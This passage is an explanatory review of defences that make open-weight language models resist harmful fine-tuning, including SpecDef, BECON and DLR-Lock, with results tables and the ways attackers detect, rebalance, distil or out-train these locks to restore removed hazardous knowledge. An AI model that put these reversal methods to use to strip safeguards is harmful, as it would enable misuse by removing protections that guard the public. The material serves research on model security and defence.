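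Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on Llama-3.1-8B after other researchers' methods had removed some hazardous knowledge from it. They raised the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored the knowledge within about 120 steps at every learning rate tried. With α = 10,000, every run diverged, meaning its perplexity at least doubled. Scores on standard tests changed by no more than about one point, even at α = 1 billion.

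The lock was less reliable against a different attack, which trained the same base model to give harmful answers. α had to reach 1 million before every run of this attack diverged. The lock also held in GPT-OSS-20B, a larger language model, at α = 10,000 but not consistently at 1,000. Smaller values of α sometimes sped up the attack. Rosati and colleagues attribute this to larger gradients combined with steps still short enough to be stable.

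An attacker might respond by changing the optimiser. Sakamoto and colleagues multiplied one factor in a small matrix problem by 100 and divided the other by 100. Plain gradient descent diverged at two of three learning rates and almost stalled at the third. Adam converged at all three, though more slowly, because it scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Adam failed against SpecDef, which uses much larger multipliers. Rosati and colleagues also tried three optimisers designed to account for curvature or the geometry of the weights. Muon was the most resistant of the three, but all its runs diverged at α = 100,000.

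### Why clipping the weights doesn't remove the lock

Norm clipping partly repairs *NNSplitter*'s models because their very large weights are errors, but a spectrally deformed model needs its large values to compute the correct output. If an attacker clips the 3,000 in the example to 3, the extra layer still divides by 1,000, and the output is 0.003 times the input instead of 3 times. Rosati and colleagues report that simple rescaling and reducing numerical precision ruined the model, and they expect clipping to do the same.

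A limit on single weights also barely constrains the matrix as a whole. In a layer with 4,096 rows and columns, if the weights are random with a typical size of 0.01, the largest singular value is about 1.3. If every weight is exactly 0.01, it is about 41, so the matrix can stretch an input 32 times as much even though no single weight stands out.

Rescaling a whole matrix limits its norm but can leave the imbalance in place. Dividing the deformed matrix by 1,000 gives singular values of 3 and 0.001. To keep the model working, the attacker has to multiply the extra layer by 1,000, which gives that layer singular values of 1 and 1,000. The large singular value is now in a different layer and direction. To remove the imbalance, the attacker has to rescale each direction separately and make the opposite change in the other layer.

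### Writing the same model another way

Rebalancing works because the owner's transformation preserves the model's answers, and such transformations can be reversed. In the two-weight example, an attacker can detect the lock from the norms of 100 and 0.01 in neighbouring layers. Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that an informed attacker can detect and reverse locks of this kind with negligible effort. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to SpecDef, since multiplying the deformed matrix by the extra layer recovers the original matrix.

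A stealthier version might hide this, but Rosati and colleagues proved that hiding it would not be enough. If an attacker spreads a large stretch over *k* layers, each layer needs only the *k*th root of the total. Three layers with a stretch of 100 each have the same combined effect as one layer with a stretch of 1,000,000, and each allows a far higher learning rate than that single layer would.

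The extra model size and computation this requires grow much more slowly than α. In a fully locked 360-million-weight model, the attacker needed a model about 4 times as large at α = 100,000. At α = 10 million, the model had to be about 10 times as large, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Locking also burdens the owner, because the extra layers had already more than doubled the model's size. Under standard assumptions about the network, the proof covers every method that uses high curvature to slow the optimiser.

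Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety from security. They recommend SpecDef against accidents, such as a developer unintentionally removing a chatbot's safeguards. They say this whole approach cannot guarantee protection against a determined attacker with money and expertise.

An owner could instead try to train weights that resist fine-tuning, so that no simple formula reverses the lock. Sakamoto and colleagues tested this on a small digit classifier by rewarding high curvature while penalising any change in the classifier's answers. No training run found suitable weights, although they exist, since rescaling produces them. The search itself uses gradient descent, which works badly near the weights the owner wants.

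### Flat regions and costly gradients

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used training to raise the condition number for harmful tasks only. Nguyen and colleagues object that a high condition number is not enough. A single step at a learning rate of 0.0001 still takes the rescaled two-weight network's output from 1 to 1.2, because the attacker's task happens to lie in the steep direction.

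Their method, BECON, therefore also moves the model towards a plateau, a region where the gradient on harmful examples is small. During training it takes a short trial step towards harmful behaviour and penalises any improvement on those examples. In a test where a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, raising the condition number alone cut the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 20.1%. The plateau penalty alone cut it to 10.4%, and the two together cut it to 3.7%.

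Nguyen and colleagues also tested attackers who fine-tune Llama-2-7B on harmful data only. They compared BECON with TAR, which simulates tampering during training much as *SOPHON* does, and RepNoise, which tries to replace the model's internal traces of harmful text with noise. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers:

| Method | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
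|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

BECON resists harmful fine-tuning well for ten epochs, but after 100 epochs the three methods are within about three points of each other. Higher learning rates weakened it in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues accept that it slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. The protection also lowered accuracy by about four points on two of four general tests.

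Sakamoto and colleagues' method, DLR-Lock, makes training require far more memory instead of relying on curvature. It replaces each feed-forward block of a language model with a chain of about 140 thin layers trained to give the same outputs, which hardly changes the number of weights. Training needs more memory because it has to keep or recompute each layer's values to calculate gradients, while a model that is only answering questions can discard them as soon as the next layer has used them.

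Fine-tuning the locked Qwen3-0.6B to its best result took at least 6.4 times as much computation as fine-tuning the original to the same result. For the 1.7-billion-weight version, the factor was 13.3. The locked models never matched the originals' best results. Legitimate users who want to fine-tune face the same difficulty. Locking can also reduce quality. The 8-billion-weight model's MMLU score fell from 73.0% to 58.1%, which Sakamoto and colleagues attribute to limited training and mismatched data.

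An attacker can also train ordinary blocks to imitate the thin chains. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this takes about as much compute as creating the lock. For the smallest model, that was about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly four hours on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Thin layers run less efficiently than that, so the actual time would be longer. One attacker could do this once and share the unlocked model with everyone.

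### How long the resistance lasts

Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. The most that outside testers have confirmed is only several hundred, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Rosati and colleagues also retested ten earlier defences for language models, and none withstood ordinary fine-tuning once the researchers varied the learning rate.

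Much of the gap comes from how hard testers try to break the defences. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight language models against nine kinds of tampering, running 40 trials with different settings for each pair of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model too damaged to be useful poses less danger. At least one attack succeeded against every model, with a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models included five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences, one of them defended with TAR. The study did not test *SOPHON*, SpecDef, BECON or DLR-Lock.

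Making weights hard to fine-tune doesn't stop people from changing a published model's behaviour in other ways. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal values, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning and doesn't change any weights.
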